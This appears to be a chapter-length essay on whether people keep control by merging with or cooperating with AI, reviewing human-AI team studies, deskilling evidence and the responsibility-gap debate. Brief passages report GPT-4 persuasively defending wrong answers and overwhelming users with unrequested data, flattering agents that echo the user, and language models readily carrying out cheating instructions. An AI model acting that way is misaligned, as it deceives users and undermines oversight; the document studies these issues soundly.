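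A parent who sends a child on an errand is responsible for judging whether the child is old enough and whether the road is safe. Köhler's duties for users cover that kind of judgement well. He argues only about supervised agents, but his reasons concern the risk a person knowingly takes in using something, and they apply more strongly when that person chooses not to watch it. A physician who leaves an agent writing to patients overnight is responsible for that decision, given what she knew about its errors and what she allowed it to send. If the supplier told her the agent was safe to leave alone, the supplier is responsible for having checked that it was.

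## Does a person keep more control by merging with a machine or by cooperating with it?

A physician who leaves an agent writing to her patients overnight can't correct it while she sleeps. One remedy is to join the agent more closely to her, so that it acts only through her. Another is to keep it separate but make it ask before doing anything drastic, as a good colleague would. Supporters of each remedy say it leaves the person in control.

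They may each be right about a different part of control. The table compares a patient who speaks through a brain implant with a physician whose agent is organising a staff training day.

| Part of control | Merging: the patient's speech interface | Cooperating: the physician's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | She tries to speak and words come out, with no need for instructions | She has to put her wishes into words, and the agent fills in what she leaves out |
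| Noticing | She hears every sentence, but may not be able to tell a suggested word from her own | She can examine a proposal as someone else's work, but only if the agent shows it to her |
| Refusing | She can refuse a sentence only if the system holds it back first | She can turn a proposal down if the agent asks before acting |
| Stopping | Switching it off takes away her voice | Switching it off may leave a half-finished job |
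| Doing without | Only if she has another way to speak | Only if she can still organise the day herself |

Merging makes it easier for a person to direct a machine, but cooperating makes it easier to refuse the machine's output, because a person can refuse output only while it is still a proposal. Whether someone can do without the machine depends less on whether they merge or cooperate with it than on what they can still do alone. A physician whose software has run her calendar for ten years may need it almost as badly as a patient needs her implant.

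### Riders and centaurs

In *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, the engineers Flemisch and Baltzer (2022) distinguish reversible from non-reversible symbiosis. A rider and a horse work together closely, but their symbiosis is reversible because the rider can still make the journey without the horse, by dismounting and walking. A centaur, the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, is an example of non-reversible symbiosis because neither half can live or act without the other.

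Flemisch and Baltzer also describe how a reversible symbiosis can become non-reversible. Suppose a person and her partner, a sheep, each have their own way of coping with a condition such as cold. If she wears wool but keeps her own protection, she can give up the wool again. If the wool replaces her own protection, the pair has only one defence against cold, and she can't leave without losing it. Flemisch and Baltzer think this happened when people began to wear clothes and gradually lost their fur. The history is doubtful, since people may have lost their fur first, but nobody in a cold country can now do without clothes in winter.

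Clothes also come off every night, so a symbiosis can be non-reversible even when nothing joins the partners physically. An engineer therefore can't make a machine easy to give up just by keeping it out of the user's body. Flemisch and Baltzer call satellite navigation partially reversible, because heavy use can weaken people's ability to find their way unaided. They don't think every lost skill matters. Most people today can't ride a horse, and they manage well because other transport is easier to use. But a soldier who can't navigate unaided is in serious trouble if the enemy jams the signal.

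Engineers have mostly used "symbiosis" only in its positive sense. In biology the word also covers parasitism, and Flemisch and Baltzer suggest that some technology is parasitic, such as games whose makers sell extra playing time to addicted players. They want people to choose consciously which symbioses to accept. This is good advice but hard to follow, because people seldom lose a skill through a single decision. For example, a driver who sensibly uses a navigation system on each trip can gradually forget the streets without ever choosing to.

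### Interfaces instead of artificial agents

Some enactivists, who explain the mind by an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, think that people have no artificial agent to cooperate with. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An autonomous agent keeps itself in existence. An organism does this by constantly feeding, repairing and regulating itself.
2. This activity gives the organism its own way of behaving towards its surroundings. The relation is lopsided, because the organism regulates the exchange and the surroundings don't.
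3. Most current machines, and perhaps all of them, do nothing of the kind. A parked car doesn't starve.
4. So these machines aren't autonomous agents. They are interfaces through which people perceive the world and act on it.

The advice for designers is to build interfaces that enlarge the agency people already have, and to stop trying to duplicate that agency. Users should be able to absorb these interfaces into their own ways of perceiving and acting, as a blind person does with a white cane. Devices that combine living tissue with machinery might make this easier.

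The argument uses "autonomous agent" in a much stricter sense than List and Pettit use "agent". Pettit's bottle-righting robot doesn't meet the condition in the first premise, yet it has a goal and acts on it. Someone who favours cooperation can therefore accept all four steps and reply that software can book a patient on the wrong date without being alive.

The advice also suits only people who are willing to stay busy, because an interface keeps its user in control by requiring her to operate it. A white cane leaves its owner in control because it does nothing when she isn't holding it, and for the same reason no one would want a tool like it to deal with referral letters overnight. Where the advice is sound, it doesn't depend on the biological argument, since Shneiderman recommends much the same thing, under the name "supertools", without any theory of life.

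### A partner that can object

The main argument for keeping the machine separate is that only a separate agent can disagree with its user. A horse, for example, has its own eyes and doesn't want to fall, so it may stop at a ditch that its rider hasn't seen.

The extended mind's requirement that a person automatically endorse the information she retrieves supports this argument. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* says that such information is exempt from critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". Suppose the physician tells her agent to drop every patient who has missed two appointments, and it replies that one of them was in hospital both times. She can check that claim. If a merged system gave her only a vague feeling of doubt, she wouldn't know where the feeling came from or how much weight to give it.

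This benefit comes more from the machine's being separate from the user than from its being an agent. A smoke alarm can alert a cook who thinks all is well, though it is hardly an agent. The partner also has to be able to detect what the user misses. An agent that gives the answer it has learned to predict the physician would give is no more of a check than a flattering assistant.

Just as a horse that can stop at a ditch can also bolt, an agent that acts on its own assessment may be wrong, or may follow its maker's wishes instead of the user's. The physician would probably do best with an agent that can object but can't act until she agrees, which would give her most of the protection with much less risk.

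*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) tries to combine merging with cooperation. It proposes a design for extended reality, meaning displays that add to or replace what a person sees, and treats the person and the AI as one coupled system. Piumsomboon warns that users of such displays may not know where their own intentions end and the system's suggestions begin, so the design preserves their right to endorse, contest and override what the AI does. In one example, an air traffic control manager reviews a queue of routes that the AI has drafted and can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

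That safeguard works by partly separating the two again. While the manager is deciding whether to send a clearance, the draft is separate from her own judgment of it. *Self++* is a plan for building and evaluating such systems, so whether users would keep their independence is still an open question.

### People as the machine's extension

Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, describes what he calls human-extended machine cognition, in which a machine's processing runs through one or more people, who become part of its cognition. Most writers on extended minds start instead with a person and ask which devices are part of that person's mind. Smart's examples are citizen science and "human computation", in which a system uses people as processing units. For instance, a program that sorts photographs of galaxies might send the blurred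 ones to volunteers and use their answers to continue sorting.

Smart doesn't think every machine that benefits from people extends into them. Google's search ranking relies on the links people put in their web pages, and Amazon's recommendations rely on what customers have bought. In these cases, he says, people only make the machine's problem easier, much as Rupert thinks Otto's notebook helps him without being part of his mind.

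He presents the idea mainly as a way to build better machines. He reasons that if human intelligence depends on combining brains with things outside them, machine intelligence may also need both kinds of component.

The arrangement gives the people involved little control. A volunteer can refuse a photograph, but the program will send it to someone else. She doesn't set the program's goal, can't stop it and may never learn what it did with her answer. Neither depends on the other. A human in the loop may therefore control only her own small contribution. The same would be true of the physician's receptionist if the booking system only sent her the handwriting it couldn't read.

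### Consultants as cyborgs and centaurs

Researchers have tested only part of this comparison. They have measured who directs the work, how often people fail to notice or reject a wrong answer, and how well people perform once the system is taken away. The claims above about stopping a machine, and about a second agent's objections as a safeguard, rest on argument rather than experiments. The experiments also used chatbots and image-reading software, not implants, so they compare ways of working with a machine and don't test whether it matters that the machine is part of the body.

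Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, studied 244 consultants who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to recommend a brand and write a memo to the chief executive. Nobody told the consultants how to work with the model, and the researchers analysed nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it to see what they did.

| Style | Share of consultants | Who chose what to do | Who chose how to do it | Skills gained, according to the researchers |
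|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | The consultant | Largely GPT-4 | Working with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | The consultant | The consultant | Knowledge of the field |
| Self-automator | 27% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Neither |

The labels are misleading. These "centaurs" kept their own work apart from the machine's, so they resemble Flemisch and Baltzer's rider rather than their centaur. The "cyborgs" had no devices in their bodies. They talked to GPT-4 throughout the task, gave it roles to play, challenged its answers and had it revise them.

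*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Self-automators instead pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44 per cent of them accepted the result unchanged.

Centaurs were the most accurate group. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work, as careful users are supposed to do, and then accepted a confident defence of a wrong answer. The consultants who came closest to making AI part of their thinking were less accurate than those who kept it more separate, although Tong expects such integration to bring lasting gains.

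This is modest evidence for cooperation. The consultants chose their own styles, so perhaps the better analysts preferred to do their own analysis. Only about 34 of them were centaurs. Everyone had GPT-4, so comparing the three groups can't show how well they would have done without it. A stronger experiment would assign the styles at random.

*Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when consultants in a related study challenged the model, its replies appealed to their logic, trust and emotions, and sometimes overwhelmed them with data they hadn't requested. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study, concludes in an MIT Sloan article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

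That goes too far. The commentator Stephen Downes notes that the study used GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the task had one correct answer. He adds that a student might also defend her work against a professor. But the study exposes a weakness in the argument for a partner that can object. The physician benefits from her agent's objections only if she can tell a good objection from one that is merely persuasive.

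### Do people and AI do better together?

Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments let people play with the help of computers. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) recounts that these teams, called centaurs, beat the best people and the best machines playing alone. The players said they had worked out what the person and the computer each did better. Human teammates often work this out by talking, but people can't do that with a neural network that can't explain its moves.

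Later experiments have been less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They measure differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means people working with AI did better than whatever the table compares them with.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
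|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of person and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Margondai and colleagues explain that the result in the 2024 data depended on which was better. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They also describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92.

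The 2024 meta-analysis gave some reason to hope that newer systems would change this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The new figure counts against that hope, though it comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers, the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

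The finding most relevant to the choice between merging and cooperating is that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, they improved more on people alone and also did better relative to the stronger member. This fits the consultants' results. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, and because the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests.

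Combining a person's finished judgement with a machine's doesn't seem to help much. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about business ventures with what later happened. The combined predictions of the best human expert and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real outcomes, no better than the model's alone. But neither side could respond to the other in that test, and such exchanges are the main reason to have a partner that disagrees.

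These figures show that keeping control can lead to worse results, though none of them measures control directly. If the AI alone would have done better than the pair, the person must sometimes have overruled it wrongly or used it badly. A physician might still prefer to decide for herself, because she has to answer for the result and the machine can't. But her right to refuse the machine's advice protects patients only if she knows when to refuse it.

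How much control people lose may also depend on what developers aim for. Andreas Haupt of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that testing models by themselves on human tasks makes them better at those tasks but not at working with people. He favours "centaur evaluations", which score the person and the model together, though these cost more and are harder to reproduce than tests of the model alone.

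### Noticing the machine's mistakes

A person can reject a machine's wrong answer only if she notices that it's wrong. In a 2023 experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

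Keeping a machine separate from its user doesn't guarantee that the user will scrutinize it. The radiologists knew that the suggestions came from something other than themselves, and many followed them anyway. In another 2023 study, radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's correct predictions too little weight, so having it didn't improve their average performance.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. This finding relies on self-reports, and thinking less critically could be harmless if the confidence was justified.

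A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues shows why self-reports should be read with caution. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, with and without AI tools. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have changed since, and the researchers now treat the slowdown as historical. But if people can misjudge so badly whether a tool saves them time, they may also misjudge how much of the work they still control.

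Better interfaces might help. MIT Sloan reports that companies could show how uncertain an AI's answers are, or require employees to answer a few questions before they start, to make them stop and think. Both measures would make merging with a machine less seamless.

### What can people still do when the system is gone?

Flemisch and Baltzer's question about reversibility is partly about skill, and the most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

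This would be a serious warning if the doctors had lost skill, but Margondai and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that they did. The study covered only nineteen endoscopists, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, though it probably would have if the doctors had become worse at finding them. Because the study was observational, it can't separate lost skill from a change in patients.

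The evidence on writing is weaker still. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83 per cent of those who used the model couldn't quote accurately from what they had just written. That suggests they hadn't taken much of it in, but it doesn't show that they became worse writers. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and a comment published in 2026 identified problems with its analysis.

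The evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. In a 2020 study, regular users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, as Flemisch and Baltzer would expect. But classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more technology. Neither the calculator studies nor the analysis of older adults covered software that writes the user's answer.

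Research on pilots may be a better guide. Automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next. Similarly, a physician who stopped booking appointments herself would still know how to use the calendar, but she might be slower to see which referral letters were urgent.

These studies compare people who had a machine with people who didn't, or the same people before and after, so they don't show whether merging weakens skills more than cooperating does. The consultants provide a hint, since those who did their own analysis learned about the field as they worked. But the self-automators, who handed a task to a separate machine, were also cooperating in a loose sense. How much of the work a person still does probably matters more than how closely she is joined to the machine.

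Margondai and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for any skill a person wants to keep, as pilots practise flying by hand. The physician could read the letters and book the appointments herself one day a month. If that day goes badly, she will learn, while the software still works, that her arrangement with it is less reversible than she thought.

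## Who is responsible when no one directed or foresaw the outcome?

A physician who regularly books appointments herself will notice more of her software's mistakes, but she still can't predict all of them. Some philosophers think such surprises cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap* and illustrated it with the lifts in an office tower. The lifts learn from how people move through the building and adjust to keep waiting times short. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will get close to the best average waiting time in the long run, but it couldn't have known what they would do that day.

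Ordinarily, according to Matthias, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. The operator has control over the machine because he can learn from the manual what it will do. He can't learn this from a manual if the machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so not all of its errors are defects that a better programmer would have removed.

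Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose this target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for deaths like these, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

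Their reasoning comes to this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of it and enough control over it.
2. Learning machines sometimes cause harm that nobody who built, sold or used them could foresee or control.
3. The machine isn't responsible for this harm, because it isn't a moral agent.
4. No group made up of people and machines is responsible for it either.
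5. Someone ought to be responsible for it.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

I added the fourth premise to their case because, without it, a group could still be responsible for the outcome. Each description of the machine gives a reason to reject one of the premises.

| Description | Premise it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 2 | Whoever makes or uses a risky machine can foresee the kind of harm, if not the particular event |
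| Extension | 2 | On the strong reading, the device is part of the user, so no separate machine has escaped her control |
| Cyborg | 2, for some acts | A decoded act is the person's own if she intends it, can perceive it and can stop it |
| Partner | 2, or possibly 3 | The human partner supervises the machine, and a future machine might be able to answer for itself |
| Hybrid collective | 4 | The group as a whole is a responsible agent |

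The extension and cyborg replies work badly for machines that act while their users are asleep, so most of the debate concerns the others.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. The lift manufacturer couldn't predict that one long wait, but it knew that its lifts would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it covers many of the cases that worry people. His explanation of the surprises also fits some current systems poorly, because most language models don't change their internal settings while people use them. They surprise their makers because they are complicated and because users put them in situations that nobody tested. Makers can reduce the second problem by testing more situations.

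### Is the gap new, and does it matter?

In a true responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody at fault. People sometimes see a gap where they only lack information. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but is long gone. The chapter also describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew had left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made the ship unstable. Many people were at fault, and investigators struggled to determine how much each was to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

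*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI always reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. The claim is probably right about most accidents with commercial software, which many firms build together. It is harder to accept for a single careful inventor whose only machine does something she had no reason to expect.

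Demirtas (2025) states his position in his title, *AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic*. His earlier dissertation compares a soldier who deploys an AI weapon to one who shoots an arrow. If the second soldier took every reasonable precaution and the arrow still kills the wrong person, she isn't responsible for the death, and Demirtas thinks the same is true of the soldier with the AI weapon. Matthias's own paper supports the claim that the gap is not new. Before he discusses learning machines, Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. A sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay send the vehicle into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. So harm for which nobody is responsible is older than machine learning, and Matthias can claim only that it is becoming more common.

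Filler makes a related point about war in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026). Artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles had already put distance between soldiers and the people they killed, and AI continues this trend. But distance doesn't necessarily remove control, since a gunner who never sees the house he destroys still chose where to aim.

John Danaher, whose exchange with Matthias was reported by The Irish Times (2023), goes further than Demirtas and thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is thinking of choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. If a machine chooses, no doctor has to carry the blame. This is humane towards the doctor, but the other patient's family may want a person to explain the decision, and somebody still chose how the machine would rank patients.

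Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can accept that a responsibility gap exists and remain untroubled by it. In his view, such a gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. His main target is the philosopher Peter Königs, who also holds that gaps may exist but needn't worry anyone. Königs had anticipated the objection and answered that if the definition includes the badness, there are no responsibility gaps.

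The dispute is therefore partly about what "gap" means. If a gap is any harm for which nobody is responsible, Demirtas is right that gaps are old and often unproblematic. If it is a harm for which someone *ought* to be responsible, his arrow example doesn't contain one, and he agrees with Köhler, who calls such cases accidents. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts that are more precise, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

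Some of the disagreement would remain even if the terms were better defined. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to an older dispute about how much weight to give feelings such as resentment. People who think responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment will notice when there is no one to resent, while those who care more about preventing harm will ask whether the precautions were good enough.

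Champagne also rejects the comparison with the arrow. An arrow can go wrong only by malfunctioning, he says, whereas an autonomous machine can do something terrible while working properly. He compares the machine instead to the bullets in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly, and asks whether a policeman who fired one would be responsible for where it went. But a policeman who knows how these bullets behave seems reckless to fire them at all. Champagne is also writing about machines with something like free will, which he says nobody has built, so his argument doesn't show that a booking system produces a responsibility gap.

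A better objection to Demirtas is that if people get used to calling a software company's failures bad luck, the company has less reason to look for them. An archer can do little more than aim carefully, but a software company regularly decides how much to spend on testing. Demirtas could reply that a company that tests too little hasn't taken every reasonable precaution, so it is to blame. That is correct, but a patient can rarely find out how much testing the company did.

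### Can someone simply accept responsibility?

If nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, perhaps someone can volunteer to take it on. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that an army commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as one of the burdens of high rank. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call their version a "moral gambit". People who design or deploy such a weapon know that they can't predict everything it will do, and if they go ahead anyway, they accept responsibility for what they couldn't predict. *A Moral Bind?* reports that Taddeo and Blanchard also suggest institutions to help people understand what they are accepting.

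Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, reply that knowing about a risk doesn't make anyone responsible for what happens. A tourist who knows she might be mugged on holiday isn't to blame if she is. But the tourist risks her own safety, while an officer who launches a weapon risks other people's, and people do hold each other responsible for dangers they impose on strangers. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's better objection is that the commander's blank cheque is a form of scapegoating, since it punishes a person for something she didn't do because no one else is available. The blank cheque also can't work for the owner of a self-driving car, who holds no high office.

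In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener asks whether a person can take responsibility by a speech act, much as she can permit something by consenting to it. He thinks she can, before or after the harm, and that she then has a duty to answer for it but doesn't take on blame or punishment. The physician could telephone her patient and say, "This happened in my clinic, and I will answer for it." She would then owe him an explanation, an apology and some effort to put things right. He could complain if she never rang again, so these are obligations and not only good manners.

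Nobody is obliged to accept responsibility in these cases. A conscientious physician will probably volunteer, while a supplier with better lawyers keeps quiet, and her offer may even draw attention away from the supplier. By 2023 Matthias was more worried about power than about the philosophy. He told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means confronting companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

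Kiener assumes in that article that gaps exist, to see whether people could close them. Another of Kiener's articles, *AI and Responsibility*, argues that they don't exist and that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. If so, the patient needs a rule about whom to contact first more than he needs someone to volunteer to answer for the harm.

Two other proposals name a person who is responsible whether or not she volunteers to be. Gong (2025) would mainly choose people who voluntarily did something that later put the situation out of control and who expected to benefit personally from it. This includes a clinic owner who installs untested software to save on wages, but not a charity worker who installs the same software only to help patients, even though she takes the same risk with their health. The expected benefit seems more relevant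 to who should pay than to who is to blame.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold the user responsible. In their view, only someone who can respect other people's rights and be punished for violating them has a right to act freely in society. A machine has no such right, so when it acts on its own, it acts under its user's right, and the user is responsible for what it does. They take the idea from a theory of punishment on which wrongdoers forfeit some of their rights. But that theory justifies punishing people for their own wrongdoing, and a careful user has done nothing wrong. They also hope that holding users responsible will push companies to make safer machines, which it might if users can tell which machines are safe before buying them.

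### Meaningful human control

Instead of looking for a culprit afterwards, engineers can try to build machines for which the second premise is false. The best-known account of how to do this is that of Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and give it two conditions:

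1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. This person must understand what the system can do and know that others may rightly hold her to account for it.

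The account builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who explain a person's control over her own conduct by her ability to respond to reasons. Matthias started from the same two philosophers and reached the opposite conclusion, largely because he treated being unable to predict a machine as being unable to control it. Tracking doesn't require prediction. The owner of a guide dog can't foresee its every move, but if it stops at the kerb when a car is coming, it responds to her reason for having it.

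Constant supervision is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. A receptionist who clicks "approve" under hundreds of appointment dates is supervising the system, but its decisions may still fail to reflect the physician's reasons. If it keeps average waiting times short by pushing complicated cases to the end of the queue, it follows the physician's instruction but fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the clinic is in charge of the software but doesn't understand it, while the supplier understands it but thinks the clinic is in charge.

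The conditions leave open whose reasons count when people disagree. The physician wants urgent patients seen first, the clinic's owner wants no empty slots, and the supplier wants few complaints. A system could track one person's reasons well and fail to track the others'. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition superficially by sending one employee on a course and naming her in a document as the responsible person. She would then understand the system and know that she answers for it, but without the power to change anything she would only be a scapegoat.

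A machine might also respond to the right reasons in every test and then fail on a kind of letter nobody had thought of. Tracing the failure would then lead to someone who had done everything anyone could ask of her. The account makes such cases rarer but doesn't remove them. Under it, the others are clear, because someone who puts a machine to dangerous work without checking that it meets the two conditions is reckless, and recklessness is an ordinary reason for blame.

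Matthias dismissed one obvious safeguard, having an expert verify each decision. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If every machine could have its own expert, he argued, nobody would need the machine. That is a good argument against checking every decision, but a clinic without a senior pathologist could still have one at a hospital check one sample in twenty.

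### Could the machine or the group be responsible?

The third premise is that machines can't be responsible, usually on the grounds that they lack some capacity. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says that a responsible agent must at least be able to feel the effect of other people's praise, anger or punishment. The chapter doesn't rule out that machines might one day be able to. It describes a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with chips that do the same job, and asks whether it is obvious that the person would stop feeling pain. But feeling pain wouldn't be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and aren't moral agents.

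In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would still not be responsible, because of how it came to have them. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, which takes an agent's history into account. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who formed her own values over many years. Her colleague Beth prefers an easier life until her dean has her secretly brainwashed, and she wakes up with Ann's values. Even then, only Ann is autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to decide what to care about. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position because it is a product of engineering.

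An obvious objection is that parents shape a child's values before she can judge them, and she still becomes a responsible adult. On Mele's theory, the child's case differs from Beth's because the child gradually gains the ability to question what her parents taught her, whereas Beth already had that ability and the brainwashers bypassed it. But this distinction may also support holding some robots responsible. If a machine left the factory with few fixed values, acquired others over twenty years of dealing with people, and could revise them all, its history would be more like a child's than like Beth's. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is strongest for a machine whose makers install its final values before it can assess them.

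If Beth's new values lead her to be cruel to a student, people will blame the dean who gave her those values. Engineers who install a machine's values are in a somewhat similar position, although the dean wanted the result he got and the engineers may not have.

The fourth premise is about groups. People already hold companies responsible for things that no single employee did, and David Gunkel's third response to the strain on the tool view would spread responsibility over people and devices in a similar way. Christian Neuhäuser thinks a person and a robot can form a hybrid agent, in which the robot bears responsibility for its part. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree, pointing out that no group of the people involved has the missing knowledge and control either. They also argue that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible, so adding it to the group doesn't add anyone who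 could be held responsible.

A supporter of hybrid collectives might reply that companies show that a group can have a capacity some of its parts lack. A hospital can receive a complaint, investigate it and change its rules, though its filing system cannot. But the hospital does so through people who read complaints and have the authority to act on them. If software took over those jobs too, it isn't clear who would be considering the complaints.

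Ordinary people are more willing to hold networks responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Noh in which laypeople distributed responsibility across people and AI systems. Like the earlier experiments on whether people blame humanised machines, Noh's study shows where people place responsibility, and they may be mistaken.

### Vague orders

The gap argument assumes that nobody directed the machine to do harm. But sometimes a person gives a vague order because she would rather not spell out what she wants. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a common test of cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. An honest player would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who reported ten sixes got 60.

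The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, with no machine | About 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine, with a choice of examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
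| A machine, with a goal set somewhere between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Participants who gave the machine rules had to tell it something like "if I roll a one, report a six" in order to cheat, while those who gave it a goal only had to move a dial towards profit. People cheated more when the instruction was less explicit. In later studies, Köbis and colleagues found that language models were more likely than human assistants to carry out instructions to cheat fully, so a machine may also be less likely than a person to refuse a vague or dishonest order.

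One possible explanation for the result is that people feel less guilty when a machine fills in the details. Some may also have seen a dial marked "profit" as an invitation from the researchers rather than as cheating. Turning the dial once is also less trouble than telling six separate lies. The stakes were tiny, and nobody in particular lost money, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a company would behave this way.

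But the experiment does weaken the excuse "I never told the machine to do that." Participants who chose profit didn't write the false reports and may not have known exactly what the machine would report. They could still easily foresee that it would inflate the rolls, so they were responsible for the cheating. A clinic owner who tells her system to "maximise income" and asks no questions about the bills it sends is in much the same position. When someone offers this excuse, we have reason to ask whether she had a clearer way to instruct the machine and why she didn't use it.

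### How law chooses a description

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree on how to describe autonomous machines, so lawmakers choose a description, at least for deciding who pays. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed the new status. In 2020 Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

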